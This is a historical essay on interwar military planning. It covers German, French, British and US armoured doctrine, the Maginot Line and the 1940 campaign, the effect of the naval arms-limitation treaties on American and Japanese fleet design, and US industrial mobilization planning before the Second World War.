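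In the early 1920s the German army published its conclusions in a manual on combined-arms fighting, which discussed tanks although Germany was not allowed to have any. Troops trained with cars covered in wood and canvas to look like tanks. After an exercise with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains, Seeckt wrote in January 1922 that mobility was an important way to make up for Germany's military weakness. He admitted that much about the tactical use of vehicles was still unclear and ordered every staff to study the report on the exercise. From 1929 to 1933 German officers tested tank prototypes at Kama, a secret tank school near Kazan in the Soviet Union.

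In 1932 Generals Werner von Fritsch and Ludwig Beck began rewriting the German army's main manual, the *Truppenführung*, and both soon rose to the top of the army. Murray calls it the finest manual of its kind ever written. It told soldiers to use their initiative in carrying out their missions. But *Au contact* (Passmore, 2026) points out that its writers did not envisage independent armoured divisions.

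The German army formed its first three panzer (armoured) divisions in October 1935. Each combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and signallers, so that the tanks would not have to wait for men on foot and horse-drawn guns. In *Challenging the United States Symmetrically and Asymmetrically* (Matthews, ed., 1998), the historian Robert Doughty accepts the view of James Corum, Seeckt's biographer, that these divisions evolved naturally from methods developed in the First World War and the 1920s.

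This account gives less credit to Heinz Guderian, the general whose memoirs made him famous as the man who forced tanks on a reluctant army. Megargee (2020), in *Blind Spots in the German Army's Interwar Modernization*, remarks that much of the praise for Guderian came from Guderian himself. He was important, but General Oswald Lutz directed the development of the armoured forces, and Guderian's ideas fitted what most German officers already believed about attack. Doughty finds that a weak economy and Hitler's hurry held back the motorised forces more than conservative generals did. In 1940 panzer divisions still made up less than a tenth of the army.

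### Early starts in Britain and the United States

Britain had invented the tank and was well ahead of Germany in testing a mixed force of this kind. In 1927 the army assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force on Salisbury Plain, with tanks, armoured cars, motorised machine-gunners and engineers, and artillery towed by vehicles. In one of its main exercises, it outmanoeuvred an infantry division supported by cavalry. The exercises also exposed practical difficulties, such as moving vehicles of very different speeds together and controlling them with few radios. These difficulties were good reasons for more trials, but the army broke up the force after the 1928 season.

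The tank theorist J. F. C. Fuller turned down command of this force because the post came with other duties. He later left the army and published *Generalship: Its Diseases and Their Cure*. Murray attributes his break with the army partly to its dislike of intellectual soldiers and partly to his sharp temper.

The British army did not appoint a committee to study the lessons of the war until 1932, under Lieutenant General Walter Kirke. By then German officers had been training with the results of Seeckt's study for about ten years. Kirke's committee frankly criticised the army's wartime performance, and the next Chief of the Imperial General Staff, Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, circulated a toned-down version of its report. But he was not opposed to tanks, since he also created a permanent tank brigade.

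Planning for tanks was harder for British officers than for the Germans, because until early 1939 their government did not intend to send a large army to Europe. The army spent most of its time policing the empire, where a heavy armoured force would have been little use. By the late 1930s it was buying slow, thickly armoured tanks to support infantry and fast, lightly armoured ones to do the work of cavalry.

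In the United States, boards of officers under Pershing concluded in 1919 that the tank was an aid to infantry and could not win battles alone. Congress then abolished the wartime Tank Corps and, in the National Defense Act of 1920, put tanks under the infantry. The boards' conclusion was reasonable given the experience of 1918. The British attacked near Amiens that August with more than 400 tanks, and only 145 were fit to fight the next day. But tanks improved quickly, and the infantry's control of them was now set by law, which was much harder to change than a manual. Dwight Eisenhower, then a young tank officer, later recalled that after he argued for faster tanks in a 1920 article, his superiors threatened him with a court-martial if he published such ideas again.

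Secretary of War Dwight Davis watched the British experiment in 1927 and had a similar American force assembled in Maryland. Its tanks were mostly worn-out wartime models, and it lasted only a few months. The cavalry later bought tanks by calling them "combat cars". The Army created an Armored Force in July 1940, a few weeks after France fell.

### The French methodical battle

The French army entered the 1930s with more tanks than any of these armies and a detailed doctrine for using them. In the methodical battle, artillery first shelled the enemy's positions. Infantry and tanks then advanced a short way to a set line and stopped while the guns prepared to support the next advance. Senior commanders controlled the timetable. In defence, the army would hold a continuous front, seal off any breach and only then counterattack. The provisional manual of 1921 set out this approach, and Passmore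 sums up its main idea as artillery conquering ground and infantry occupying it.

French officers had good reasons to be cautious. In August 1914 their infantry had attacked in masses, often without reconnaissance or artillery support, and suffered terrible losses. After the mutinies of 1917, General Philippe Pétain restored the army's confidence partly by attacking only where he had overwhelming artillery. The doctrine also suited the soldiers available. From the end of the 1920s, conscripts served for only one year and then stayed in the reserve until they were 48.

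Eugenia Kiesling, in *Arming Against Hitler* (1996), argues that the French high command chose a doctrine it thought an army reliant on reservists could carry out, and then persuaded itself that this was the best way to fight. She argues convincingly that a sudden switch to German methods would have been unrealistic, because reservists who trained for a few weeks every few years could not easily have learned to improvise. But the high command could have prepared for an enemy that moved faster than French plans assumed.

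Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* reports that France spent only 0.15 per cent of its army budget on communications equipment from 1923 to 1939. Telephones and timetables were enough for the methodical battle as long as the front stayed still. Once the front moved, an army whose senior commanders made most decisions needed news to travel faster than one whose captains could decide for themselves.

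Murray says Gamelin stifled debate by ordering in 1936 that the High Command approve all articles and books before publication. He quotes the French officer André Beaufre, who remembered "a profound silence" until 1940. But Passmore describes a debate on infantry tactics that the *Revue d'infanterie* ran in 1936 with official permission. Most contributors, especially captains and lieutenants, wanted small groups of infantry to have more freedom, and the infantry manuals of 1938–39 gave it to them. The general manual of 1936 kept methodical preparation for attacks on strong positions but placed more importance on "sudden and brutal action" when the enemy was not well established.

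Cavalry officers went further, and by 1935 France had a light mechanized division that resembled a panzer division in many ways. Weapons and Warfare describes the cavalry regulation of 1939 as the army's most forward-looking guide to armoured warfare. Colonel Charles de Gaulle had proposed a professional armoured corps of 100,000 men in 1934, but according to Weapons and Warfare, both politicians and generals resisted this because it clashed with the idea of a citizen army and looked like a tool for attack. The infantry kept about half of France's modern tanks in separate battalions to support its divisions, and did not form its first armoured divisions until January 1940.

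| Army | Main study of the war | What it thought tanks were for | Armoured divisions on 10 May 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Seeckt's committees, from 1919 | Breaking through with other motorised troops and driving deep | Ten |
| France | Work on the 1921 manual | Helping infantry from line to line; scouting and screening for the cavalry | Three, plus three light mechanized |
| Britain | Kirke committee, 1932 | Slow tanks for infantry support, fast ones for cavalry work | One, not yet in France |
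| United States | Pershing's boards, 1919 | Helping riflemen advance | None |

### Why France built the Maginot Line

France had about 40 million people in the early 1930s and Germany about 65 million. Few French children had been born during the First World War, so the number of young men reaching military age each year fell by about half from 1935. France would also need two or three weeks to call up its reservists before it could fight. A sudden German attack could overrun the factories and iron mines of Lorraine in that time.

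France built the Maginot Line in response to this shortage of men and time. It ran along the German frontier from near Switzerland to the edge of the Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg. It was strongest in northern Lorraine and Alsace, where crews lived underground and fired from steel turrets. Parliament voted 2.9 billion francs for it in January 1930, and the cost rose to about 5 billion by the mid-1930s. It was named after the war minister, André Maginot, a former sergeant who was badly wounded leading a patrol in 1914.

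The Line was meant to protect only part of France. Its planners hoped that a small force in the forts could inflict heavy enough losses to deter a direct attack, so that Germany would have to come through Belgium, where France's best troops could meet the invasion. A battle there would keep the fighting off French soil and make British help more likely. Extending strong forts to the sea would have meant building through wet ground and the industrial district around Lille. The Belgians would also have taken it as a sign that France did not intend to defend them.

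This plan depended on Belgium's cooperation. When Belgium returned to neutrality in 1936, French staffs could no longer prepare positions there or agree on detailed plans with the Belgians. The French army would have to wait for a German invasion and then race forward to meet it.

Passmore finds that the frontier defence committee chose large forts partly so that officers could always watch their men. Some officers wanted many small blockhouses, but the committee feared that men in them would fight "in little fractions", linked only by telephone. The committee thus trusted junior soldiers as little as the writers of the 1921 manual had.

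### How the plan led to the Meuse

In November 1939 Gamelin decided that if Germany invaded Belgium, French and British armies would advance to the river Dyle, east of Brussels. In March 1940 he extended the plan so that the French Seventh Army would advance to Breda in the Netherlands to link up with the Dutch. This army had been in reserve near Reims and included some of France's best mobile troops. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, had warned in December that France might lack the forces to respond if the main German attack came in the centre.

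The Ardennes and, behind them, the river Meuse lay between the armies going to Belgium and the end of the main Line. Pétain told a Senate commission in 1934 that the Ardennes were impenetrable if France made special arrangements there, but few of the works were complete by 1940. Most of the divisions holding the river around Sedan consisted of older reservists with little recent training.

In a map exercise in 1938, the French general Gaston Prételat tested this weak point by assuming that German forces came through the Ardennes. He calculated that they could reach the Meuse in about sixty hours. Gamelin thought this too pessimistic. The Germans crossed the frontier at dawn on 10 May 1940 and reached the river on the evening of the 12th, almost exactly as Prételat had predicted. His judgement was not always so good. He believed in dowsing, and during the winter of 1939–40 he gave his subordinates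 the names of people who claimed to detect troop movements with a pendulum.

When the Germans reached the Meuse, French officers thought they had several days before the attack. French doctrine required an army to bring up its heavy artillery and ammunition before attacking across a defended river, and the officers expected the Germans to do the same. The Germans used aircraft instead and crossed on the afternoon of 13 May. According to Doughty, the bombing destroyed very little, but it lasted for hours and broke the will of many men in the French 55th Division.

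The French misjudged the route of the German attack partly because they had correctly predicted an earlier plan. That plan, of October 1939, put the main attack in central Belgium, where Gamelin expected it. On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft carrying part of the plan came down in Belgium, and the French obtained a copy. After this loss the Germans looked more urgently for an alternative, while Gamelin still expected the old attack. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a review of a book by the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, compares the German advance in the north to a matador's cloak and calls the Allied move to the Dyle and Breda brilliant for the Germans.

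### The forts in May and June

The Germans attacked one part of the Line in May, the small fort of La Ferté at its western end. It had two combat blocks and no artillery of its own. They reached it after the breakthrough at Sedan had exposed its flank, and its whole garrison of more than 100 men had died there by 19 May.

The main assault on the Maginot Line came in mid-June, when the French army was already retreating and had withdrawn many of the troops who held the ground between the forts. German forces broke through the lightly fortified Saar gap, crossed the Rhine and attacked some forts from behind. They took several smaller works, but no large artillery fort in the northeast fell to an assault before the armistice came into force on 25 June. Many crews surrendered only when French officers brought orders to do so. In the Alps, where the frontier had similar forts, small French forces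 stopped a much larger Italian army.

The Line therefore did what its builders intended. It protected the frontier while France mobilized, and it led the Germans to attack elsewhere. It also did not use up the money for tanks. France's rearmament programme of September 1936 was worth 14 billion francs, almost three times the cost of the Line, and in May 1940 France had more than 3,000 modern tanks in the northeast, while Germany attacked with about 2,500. Well over half of the German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a 20 mm cannon. Germany had also spent heavily on its own frontier fortifications, yet few people accuse it of static thinking for doing so.

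The French high command also used the Line badly. The forts were supposed to free men for the mobile battle, yet Gamelin left more than thirty divisions in or near them, facing fewer than twenty German ones. Passmore describes the German army group there as neither fully equipped nor fully trained. A dozen of these French divisions in reserve behind Sedan would have been worth more than anything France could have built. Seventh Army was also on its way to the Netherlands, so Gamelin had no strong central reserve, as he told Churchill on 16 May.

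The charge of static thinking is more convincing when applied to command. France still sent nine divisions, two of them armoured, towards the breach at Sedan, but they arrived piecemeal. On 14 May General Jean Flavigny had the 3rd Armoured Division and a motorised infantry division for a counterattack south of the town. He postponed it and scattered the tanks along some 20 kilometres of front to block roads and tracks. Flavigny had helped found the French mechanised cavalry and had argued for using armour in larger numbers than most of his colleagues wanted. Under pressure he followed the 1921 manual, which taught commanders to seal the breach first.

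Lower-ranking French soldiers could learn quickly. Before the German offensive, the two sides fought a small war of patrols in front of the Maginot Line. Most of the clashes took place in the department of Moselle, where Passmore estimates that about 540 French soldiers died in action between mid-October 1939 and 9 May 1940. Frightened sentries wrote home about German infiltrators who hooted like owls. French units responded by forming volunteer raiding groups, partly modelled on German ones. In December, one lieutenant's group ambushed a German patrol and captured the officer leading it. These men were learning initiative within weeks, while the generals above them had not practised making decisions at that speed.

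In *Strange Victory* (2000), Ernest May blames the French defeat mostly on intelligence and judgement. He argues that France and its allies were strong enough to win and lost because their leaders never seriously considered an attack through the Ardennes. German intelligence officers had studied how Allied commanders made decisions. In war games the winter before the attack, Colonel Ulrich Liss played the Allied side and had it react slowly, as it later did. May's explanation fits the first four days of the campaign very well, but Doughty's work on doctrine better explains the following week, when the French knew where the Germans were and still could not organise a strong counterattack.

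### Was there a Blitzkrieg?

Karl-Heinz Frieser's research led him to reject the theory that Germany had worked out a new kind of war, "Blitzkrieg" or lightning war, in advance and built its army for it. He says in his preface, quoted in *The Blitzkrieg Legend by Karl-Heinz Frieser*, that he began by accepting the theory, which almost all of the roughly 1,500 books and essays he consulted supported. Günter Roth, in a preface quoted in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, calls it a myth that the German high command planned the 1940 campaign in the west as a Blitzkrieg.

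German writers had occasionally used the word "Blitzkrieg" since the mid-1930s, mainly to mean a short war. Doughty finds no theorist who linked it to a quick, decisive victory by tanks and aircraft working closely together. Germany's 1940 plan took shape over about four months from several sources. General Erich von Manstein wanted the main attack to go through the Ardennes, partly because it would give his own army group a larger role. Hitler had asked about that route before he heard of Manstein's proposal. The chief of the General Staff, Franz Halder, opposed it at first and adopted it after war games had shown what it might achieve. Frieser calls the plan an act of desperation by an army that expected to lose a long war.

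Johann von Kielmansegg, a supply officer in the 1st Panzer Division, told Frieser that his staff had no concept to follow, only the order to reach the Meuse in three days. After crossing the river, Guderian drove west on his own initiative and against Halder's instructions, so the attack moved faster than anyone had planned.

Luck helped the Germans at several points:

- About 41,000 vehicles of the main armoured group crowded onto a few roads through the Ardennes. Allied airmen saw some of the columns but did not bomb them heavily.
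- At the village of Bodange, a single company of Belgian light infantry delayed the 1st Panzer Division on the first day.
- Of the six main crossings that Guderian's corps attempted around Sedan, only one succeeded at once. The 10th Panzer Division got across because of two squads, one of them under a staff sergeant.
- General Ewald von Kleist reported that evening that all three of Guderian's divisions were over the river, so his superiors did not know how weak their foothold was.

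Doughty thinks losing a single day could have been disastrous for the Germans, though he adds that they would probably still have won, with heavier losses. Guderian wrote that success at Sedan struck him "almost as a miracle". On 17 May Halder noted in his diary that Hitler was terribly nervous and frightened by his own success.

Luck affected how easily the Germans crossed the Meuse, but their training helps explain why they were so often able to use it. The staff sergeant at Sedan went on attacking French bunkers without waiting for orders, the sort of initiative that German manuals and exercises had encouraged since the 1920s. The infantry did most of the hard fighting there, and German tanks were not across the river in strength until the morning of 14 May. The next day, at Chagny, one French rifle company with horse cavalry and a few anti-tank guns turned back most of the 1st Panzer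 Division's tanks, which were fighting without their infantry. Seeckt's insistence on combining arms was a better guide to such fighting than the later legend that credited the German victory to tanks.

So the Germans had a well-tested way of fighting battles but no tested plan for winning the war with it. Their best troops also faced some of the weakest French troops. Gross points out that Germany had expanded its army too fast after 1935 to train all of it well, so it concentrated on a few selected units.

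### What the Germans learned from winning

After beating Poland in 1939, German officers reviewed their own performance harshly and spent the winter correcting faults in training. According to Doughty, they did very little of this after beating France. Newsreels and speeches presented the campaign as the planned triumph of a new method, and the generals came to believe it. Hitler said that, by comparison, a war against the Soviet Union would be like a child's game in a sandbox.

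The Germans who planned the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union expected to win in 9 to 17 weeks. In July 1940 Halder and the army's commander-in-chief had agreed that 80 to 100 German divisions could easily defeat the 50 to 75 good divisions they thought the Soviet Union had.

German planners paid even less attention to supply. Gross writes that the German system was built for quick battles within 100 to 200 kilometres of the frontier, after which troops were largely to live off the land. Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the starting line. The plan relied on trucks to carry supplies twice as far as the army's supply experts considered feasible, and Halder ignored the problem. German officers had long regarded supply work as bad for a career. Neglecting supply had hardly mattered in France, because the panzers reached the Channel ten days after the offensive began, travelling on good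 roads and finding fuel along the way.

Murray sees the same limit in German preparations overall, which were for a war in central Europe and left the army without the supply system or intelligence for a larger one. Gross blames the General Staff for focusing on winning battles and leaving strategy to others. When its attacks failed to end a war quickly, it had no other way to overcome the enemy's greater resources. Germany had just lost a war in that way, so the committees of 1919 could have started looking for a solution, but Seeckt had not asked them to.

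On 3 July 1941, twelve days into the invasion of the Soviet Union, Halder wrote that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won in two weeks. On 11 August he wrote that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

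## Planning under naval arms limits

From 1922 until the end of 1936, treaties limited how many large warships the American, British and Japanese navies could own, how big each ship could be and where they could build bases. Armies outside Germany had more freedom and could have as many tanks as their governments would pay for.

The Washington Treaty and the London treaty of 1930 set most of these limits. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) contains the text of the first, and NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* contains the text of the second.

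| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
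| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

With a few agreed exceptions, no signatory could start a new battleship before November 1931, and the London treaty extended this pause to the end of 1936. Navies could rebuild their old battleships, but mainly to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each.

The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on the number of cruisers. According to the historian Moretz, this suited the Royal Navy, which wanted more cruisers than the Americans offered to allow.

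In Article XIX of the Washington Treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, or to improve existing repair facilities. The limits applied to Guam and the Philippines but not to Hawaii. Singapore was also exempt, because the article covered British islands only east of 110°E. Japan could not build new fortifications on Formosa or the smaller island chains around its home islands.

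### Sixty per cent or seventy

At the Washington conference, Japan sought 70 per cent of American battleship tonnage but had to accept 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. It mattered greatly to both navies because of their war planning, according to the retired Japanese admiral Takei (2020) in *Military Technology Innovation in the Second Interwar Period*. Japanese officers had concluded from repeated map exercises that with 70 per cent they might not win but would probably not lose. American planners expected their fleet to lose 30 per cent of its strength crossing the Pacific.

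An American fleet with a strength of 100 would therefore arrive with 70. It would have no advantage over a Japanese fleet of 70, but it would have an advantage of 49 to 36 over a fleet of 60 under the square rule used in the Newport war games, which compared the squares of the fleets' strengths. Both staffs treated the war as a single battle between the ships that existed when it began.

### Carriers from cancelled battlecruisers

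The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States to give up six battlecruisers it had under construction. But it let each country convert two ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal limit of 27,000. The Navy chose *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, both less than half finished. The builders kept the long hulls and powerful engines, which gave the ships a speed of about 33 knots, and put a hangar and a flight deck on top. Each ship also carried eight 8-inch guns, the most the treaty allowed.

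These two ships left 69,000 tons of the American carrier quota. Price (1989) describes the argument over how to use the remaining tonnage in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*. The General Board saw carriers mainly as scouts for the battleships and wanted ships of at least 20,000 tons, with guns and armour. Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, wanted as many flight decks as possible. He had a good case for small carriers, because a compact new aircraft could serve as both a fighter and a dive bomber. In trials, dive bombers hit 67 per cent of the time and level bombers 30 per cent.

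Moffett proposed ships of 13,800 tons, five of which would have used up the quota exactly. In 1930 the Board agreed to build one, *Ranger*, and to hold back the remaining tonnage until it had tested the ship. By 1931, before the ship could be tested, the Navy's War Plans Division had concluded from experience at sea and the games at Newport that a carrier needed a speed of 32.5 knots. *Ranger* would make only about 29. The Board then recommended two ships of almost 20,000 tons, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, and a smaller one, *Wasp*.

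Moffett understood better than the Board what carriers were for, but the Board's caution kept the Navy from spending its whole quota on ships like *Ranger*. The tonnage limit still did some harm, because *Wasp* had to fit into what remained of the quota and was built with little protection against torpedoes. A Japanese submarine torpedoed and sank it in September 1942.

### Taking the base along

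Because of Article XIX, an American fleet in the western Pacific would have nowhere to repair a damaged battleship. To make ships less dependent on bases, the General Board required new cruisers to carry enough fuel for 10,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from Pearl Harbor to Manila and back. Within the 10,000-ton limit, this left little weight for armour. Price says that the heavy cruisers designed in 1930 were protected only against 5-inch shells.

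The Navy's other response was to take repair facilities with the fleet. The Washington Treaty did not limit noncombat support ships, such as tankers and repair ships, so the Navy could have as many as Congress would fund. It also wanted floating dry docks. The crew of such a dock floods its tanks to lower it, brings the damaged ship in, and pumps the water out to lift the ship clear of the sea.

John Kuehn, a historian at the US Army's staff college, discusses this programme in *Agents of Innovation* (2009), a U.S. Naval Institute interview about his book of the same name. He says the General Board came to especially value the docks. He argues that Article XIX spurred the Navy to design a fleet that hardly needed land bases, although he adds that this produced the plans but not most of the ships.

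Friedman points out in the Hoover Institution discussion that the American fleet in the 1933 game at Newport had no floating docks. In 1934 the Navy completed one small seagoing floating dock, big enough for a destroyer. Docks that could lift a battleship in a remote harbour came only during the war, when tugs towed them across the Pacific in sections and crews joined them together. From 1944, with these docks, tankers and repair ships, the Navy could turn lagoons such as Ulithi, in the Carolines, into major bases within weeks.

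The Navy might have needed all this even without the treaty. In February 1939, two years after Article XIX had lapsed, the House of Representatives refused to spend $5 million to improve the harbour at Guam. The article also did not change American plans at once, since the 1924 version of War Plan Orange still sent the fleet straight to Manila Bay. But it gave ship designers a definite problem a decade before the war planners fully accepted that problem.

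### The flight-deck cruiser

The London treaty let a navy put landing decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. For the United States this meant eight ships of 10,000 tons. Moffett wanted to build all eight, but Admiral Pratt, the Chief of Naval Operations, wanted to build one and test it thoroughly. Rear Admiral Mark Bristol of the General Board agreed with Pratt, and complained in a letter that "the tail is wagging the dog and aircraft is the tail".

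The 1931 design had nine 6-inch guns, a 350-foot angled flight deck, and a hangar for 24 aircraft. The General Board shelved it in 1932, after President Hoover halted new naval construction. When funding resumed under Franklin Roosevelt, the Navy spent it on ordinary carriers and cruisers. Moffett died in the crash of the airship *Akron* in April 1933, and Price thinks people soon forgot the hybrid without him.

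Interest in the flight deck cruiser soon returned. The Naval Historical Center's *Proposed Flight Deck Cruiser* shows a December 1939 plan for a larger version with three 8-inch guns. A January 1941 article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1941) still recommended such ships in large numbers.

The hybrid made sense only under the quotas. It would have carried 2.4 aircraft per 1,000 tons, while *Ranger*, with 76 aircraft, carried 5.5. A navy that had run out of carrier tonnage might accept the lower figure, but by 1941 the United States could build as many carriers as it could afford. During the war it turned nine unfinished cruisers into small carriers with full flight decks, room for about 30 aircraft and no large guns. Moffett had been right that a cruiser hull could make a useful carrier, but the cruiser's guns took up space better used for aircraft.

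### How Japan made up the difference

Japanese officers hoped to wear down the American fleet before the main battle. Submarines would ambush it on its way from Hawaii. Cruisers and destroyers would then attack it at night with torpedoes, and the Japanese battleships would fight whatever was left.

Japan's plan required a torpedo that ships could fire from outside the range of American guns, and the oxygen-driven Type 93 was meant to provide it. Every Japanese cruiser and destroyer carried torpedoes, but in 1930 the US Navy's General Board removed them from American heavy cruisers to save weight for guns, aircraft and boilers. The Board assumed that only a battleship or another heavy cruiser could get within range of the cruisers' 8-inch guns. That assumption was reasonable for daylight but proved wrong in the night battles off Guadalcanal. Japanese crews had trained for such battles, and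 two collisions during a night exercise in August 1927 killed about 120 men.

The Japanese navy studied German submarines it received after the First World War, and by 1924 it had built one big enough to travel with the fleet. Takei argues that this technical success made the strategy harder to change. Designers worked on range and attacking power but paid too little attention to noise, which is probably one of the main reasons Japan lost so many submarines in the Pacific war. The navy also neglected the protection of Japan's merchant ships, although its destroyers had escorted convoys in the Mediterranean in 1917–18. It entered the war without a central organisation for convoys.

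**Weapons outside the limits.** The London treaty did not limit surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built very small torpedo boats and armed them like much larger ships. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 men died. Japan's investment in long-range land-based bombers, which the treaties did not limit, was a better choice. Such aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*.

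Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference. The United States, Britain and France then signed a new treaty without it. The new treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches but allowed larger ones if a signatory of the Washington Treaty stayed out. Japan did, and the Americans gave their next battleships 16-inch guns. The British had already ordered 14-inch guns for the *Prince of Wales* and its sisters, and kept them.

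Japanese officers were more inventive under the naval treaties, when they could not match the Americans ship for ship, than after the limits ended. Japan used much of its new freedom to build two giant battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*. Even the idea of arming ships with such large guns was older than the treaties, since Japan had test-fired a gun of about 19 inches by 1920. In January 1941 Vice Admiral Shigeyoshi Inoue, the head of naval aviation, complained that the navy seemed to have forgotten the independent kind of armament it had promised the nation. He wanted a navy built around aircraft and submarines.

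### Did the limits make the US Navy better?

Kuehn mainly argues against the belief, which he attributes to the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, that the Washington Treaty was simply bad for the Navy. He bases his case on battleship modernisation, the mobile base and the flight-deck cruiser. He also points out that the General Board based a written naval policy on the treaty in 1922. The Navy distributed the policy throughout the fleet, and the Board meant it to last ten years, with a review each year. Pearlman (2010), in *Agents of Innovation*, a review of the book, thinks Kuehn proves his point "hands down".

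For much of the interwar period the US Navy was well below the treaty limits on total tonnage, so they can hardly have forced it to be inventive then. The United States signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922 but did not begin the carrier *Ranger* until September 1931, leaving about half of its carrier quota unused for more than nine years. Congress did not authorise a navy of full treaty strength until 1934. Tight budgets and the General Board's doubts about carriers explain more of the delay than the treaty limits do.

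The US Navy would have built carriers without a treaty. Congress approved the conversion of *Langley* in 1919, and both Britain and Japan had begun purpose-built carriers before the Washington conference met. Friedman credits war gaming, not the treaty, with settling the role of naval aviation. The treaty did change the size and timing of the first American fleet carriers. Without it, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would probably have been battlecruisers, and the Navy would have had to persuade Congress to pay for two large carriers in addition to a full battleship programme.

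Britain is the best test of Kuehn's claim, because it had the same carrier quota as the United States and the same pause in battleship building. Takei, citing the historian Geoffrey Till, reports that the Royal Navy had twelve carriers at the end of the First World War but only four modern and three older ones in 1939. The treaty classed the early carriers as experimental, so Britain could have replaced them at any time, but it had little money and no single enemy to design for. Kuehn's argument is stronger if the treaty mattered only in combination with War Plan Orange, and he does say the two were closely connected.

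The limits on individual ships and on bases affected ship design from the start. The U.S. Navy could neither replace its battleships nor enlarge their guns, so it spent money on protecting them better against bombs and torpedoes. It also built ships with long range because it could not develop Guam or Manila. Both changes were useful in a war across the Pacific, regardless of how the argument about carriers was settled.

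### What the ratios left out

The ratios were a poor guide to each fleet's strength in a war. Tonnage did not measure a fleet's torpedoes or night training, and it could conceal a ship's real purpose. Japan had used up its allowance of twelve heavy cruisers, so it built the four *Mogami*-class ships as light cruisers, with turrets that it could later replace with 8-inch ones. It also completed two more ships, ordered as light cruisers, with 8-inch guns. The London treaty had allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, but in December 1941 each navy had 18.

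Japanese officers made a larger mistake by resenting the ratio as a restraint on Japan alone. The treaties also stopped the United States, which had far more industry, from building more than five battleships for every three of Japan's. Once the limits were gone, Congress authorised a much larger fleet. In 1941 the Japanese naval staff estimated that Japan's navy had about 70 per cent of American strength, the figure it had wanted since 1921, but that this would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Some officers took the forecast as a reason to fight soon. Between the end of 1942 and Japan's surrender, the US Navy commissioned 17 large carriers of the *Essex* class alone.

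## Planning the war economy

The yards that built the *Essex* carriers competed for steel, machine tools and workers with the makers of tanks, aircraft and cargo ships. American officers had been planning since 1920 how to divide such resources in a future war, because the country had done it badly in the First World War.

In 1918 the American army in France still fought mainly with French and British weapons. According to *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning*, the War Department had ordered about 10,000 field guns of 75 mm, but only 143 reached the front. Benedict Crowell, then Assistant Secretary of War, said in a remark quoted by the U.S. Army that the war had upset the old belief that preparedness was mostly a question of trained men.

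The National Defense Act of June 1920 made the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for buying the Army's supplies and planning how factories would switch to war work. A small Planning Branch did this from 1921 (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). The General Staff gave it little help. General Charles Summerall, Chief of Staff from 1926 to 1930, forbade his officers to cooperate with the Assistant Secretary's office and called its executive officer a traitor. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, founded in 1922 to coordinate the two services' purchases, did very little until its reorganisation in 1932.

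### The college and the factory surveys

Few officers knew anything about industry, so in 1924 the War Department opened the Army Industrial College. Its first class had nine students and lasted five months. Later students spent ten months studying the production agencies of the First World War and helping to draft plans for the agencies of the next war.

The founders of the college wanted officers to direct war industry, at least at the start. One of them, James Burns, argued that trained officers should hold the key positions until "Captains of Industry" could replace them inside the War Department. Hugh Johnson, a retired general who had worked on industrial mobilization in 1918, thought this absurd. He wrote in 1938 that most of the instructors "never even ran a peanut stand", and in 1939 that putting industrialists in command of armies would be just as absurd.

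By December 1941 the college had trained about 1,000 officers, enough to staff the planning offices but too few to run the economy. The Army's wartime buying organisation employed about 25,000 people, and Gropman estimates that no more than 2 per cent of them could have been graduates of the college.

The Planning Branch surveyed factories to learn what each could make in wartime, and allotted many of them in advance to particular supply services, which had bid against each other for the same plants in 1917. By 1940 planners had surveyed 30,000 firms that could supply 70,000 items.

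### The Industrial Mobilization Plan

This work produced the Industrial Mobilization Plan, the War Department's scheme for running the economy in a major war. Outlines appeared in 1922 and 1924, and full editions in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. The editions were public, and a catalogue entry for the Army and Navy Munitions Board's *Industrial mobilization plan* (1933) shows that anyone could buy that edition for 15 cents.

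The planners proposed new agencies, run mainly by civilians and answering to the President:

- **Priorities and materials.** An administrator, usually a leading industrialist, would decide which orders factories filled first and who received scarce materials.
- **Prices.** The government would control prices and could commandeer goods.
- **Labour.** A separate administrator would direct workers to where industry needed them. A director of selective service would run the draft.
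- **Contracts.** The Army and Navy would go on buying their own weapons, but could negotiate a price with a chosen firm instead of inviting bids.

The 1930 edition gave these agencies equal rank. By 1939 the planners had put an Administrator of War Resources in charge of them all. They had also drafted the necessary laws for Congress to pass when war came, including seven bills in the 1933 edition.

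The plans would take effect on M-Day, the first day of mobilization, which the planners equated with a declaration of war. They found it inconceivable that the United States would mobilize earlier. This was a fair reading of American history, but it left them without a plan for a long period between peace and war, when factories would have to make cars and tanks at the same time.

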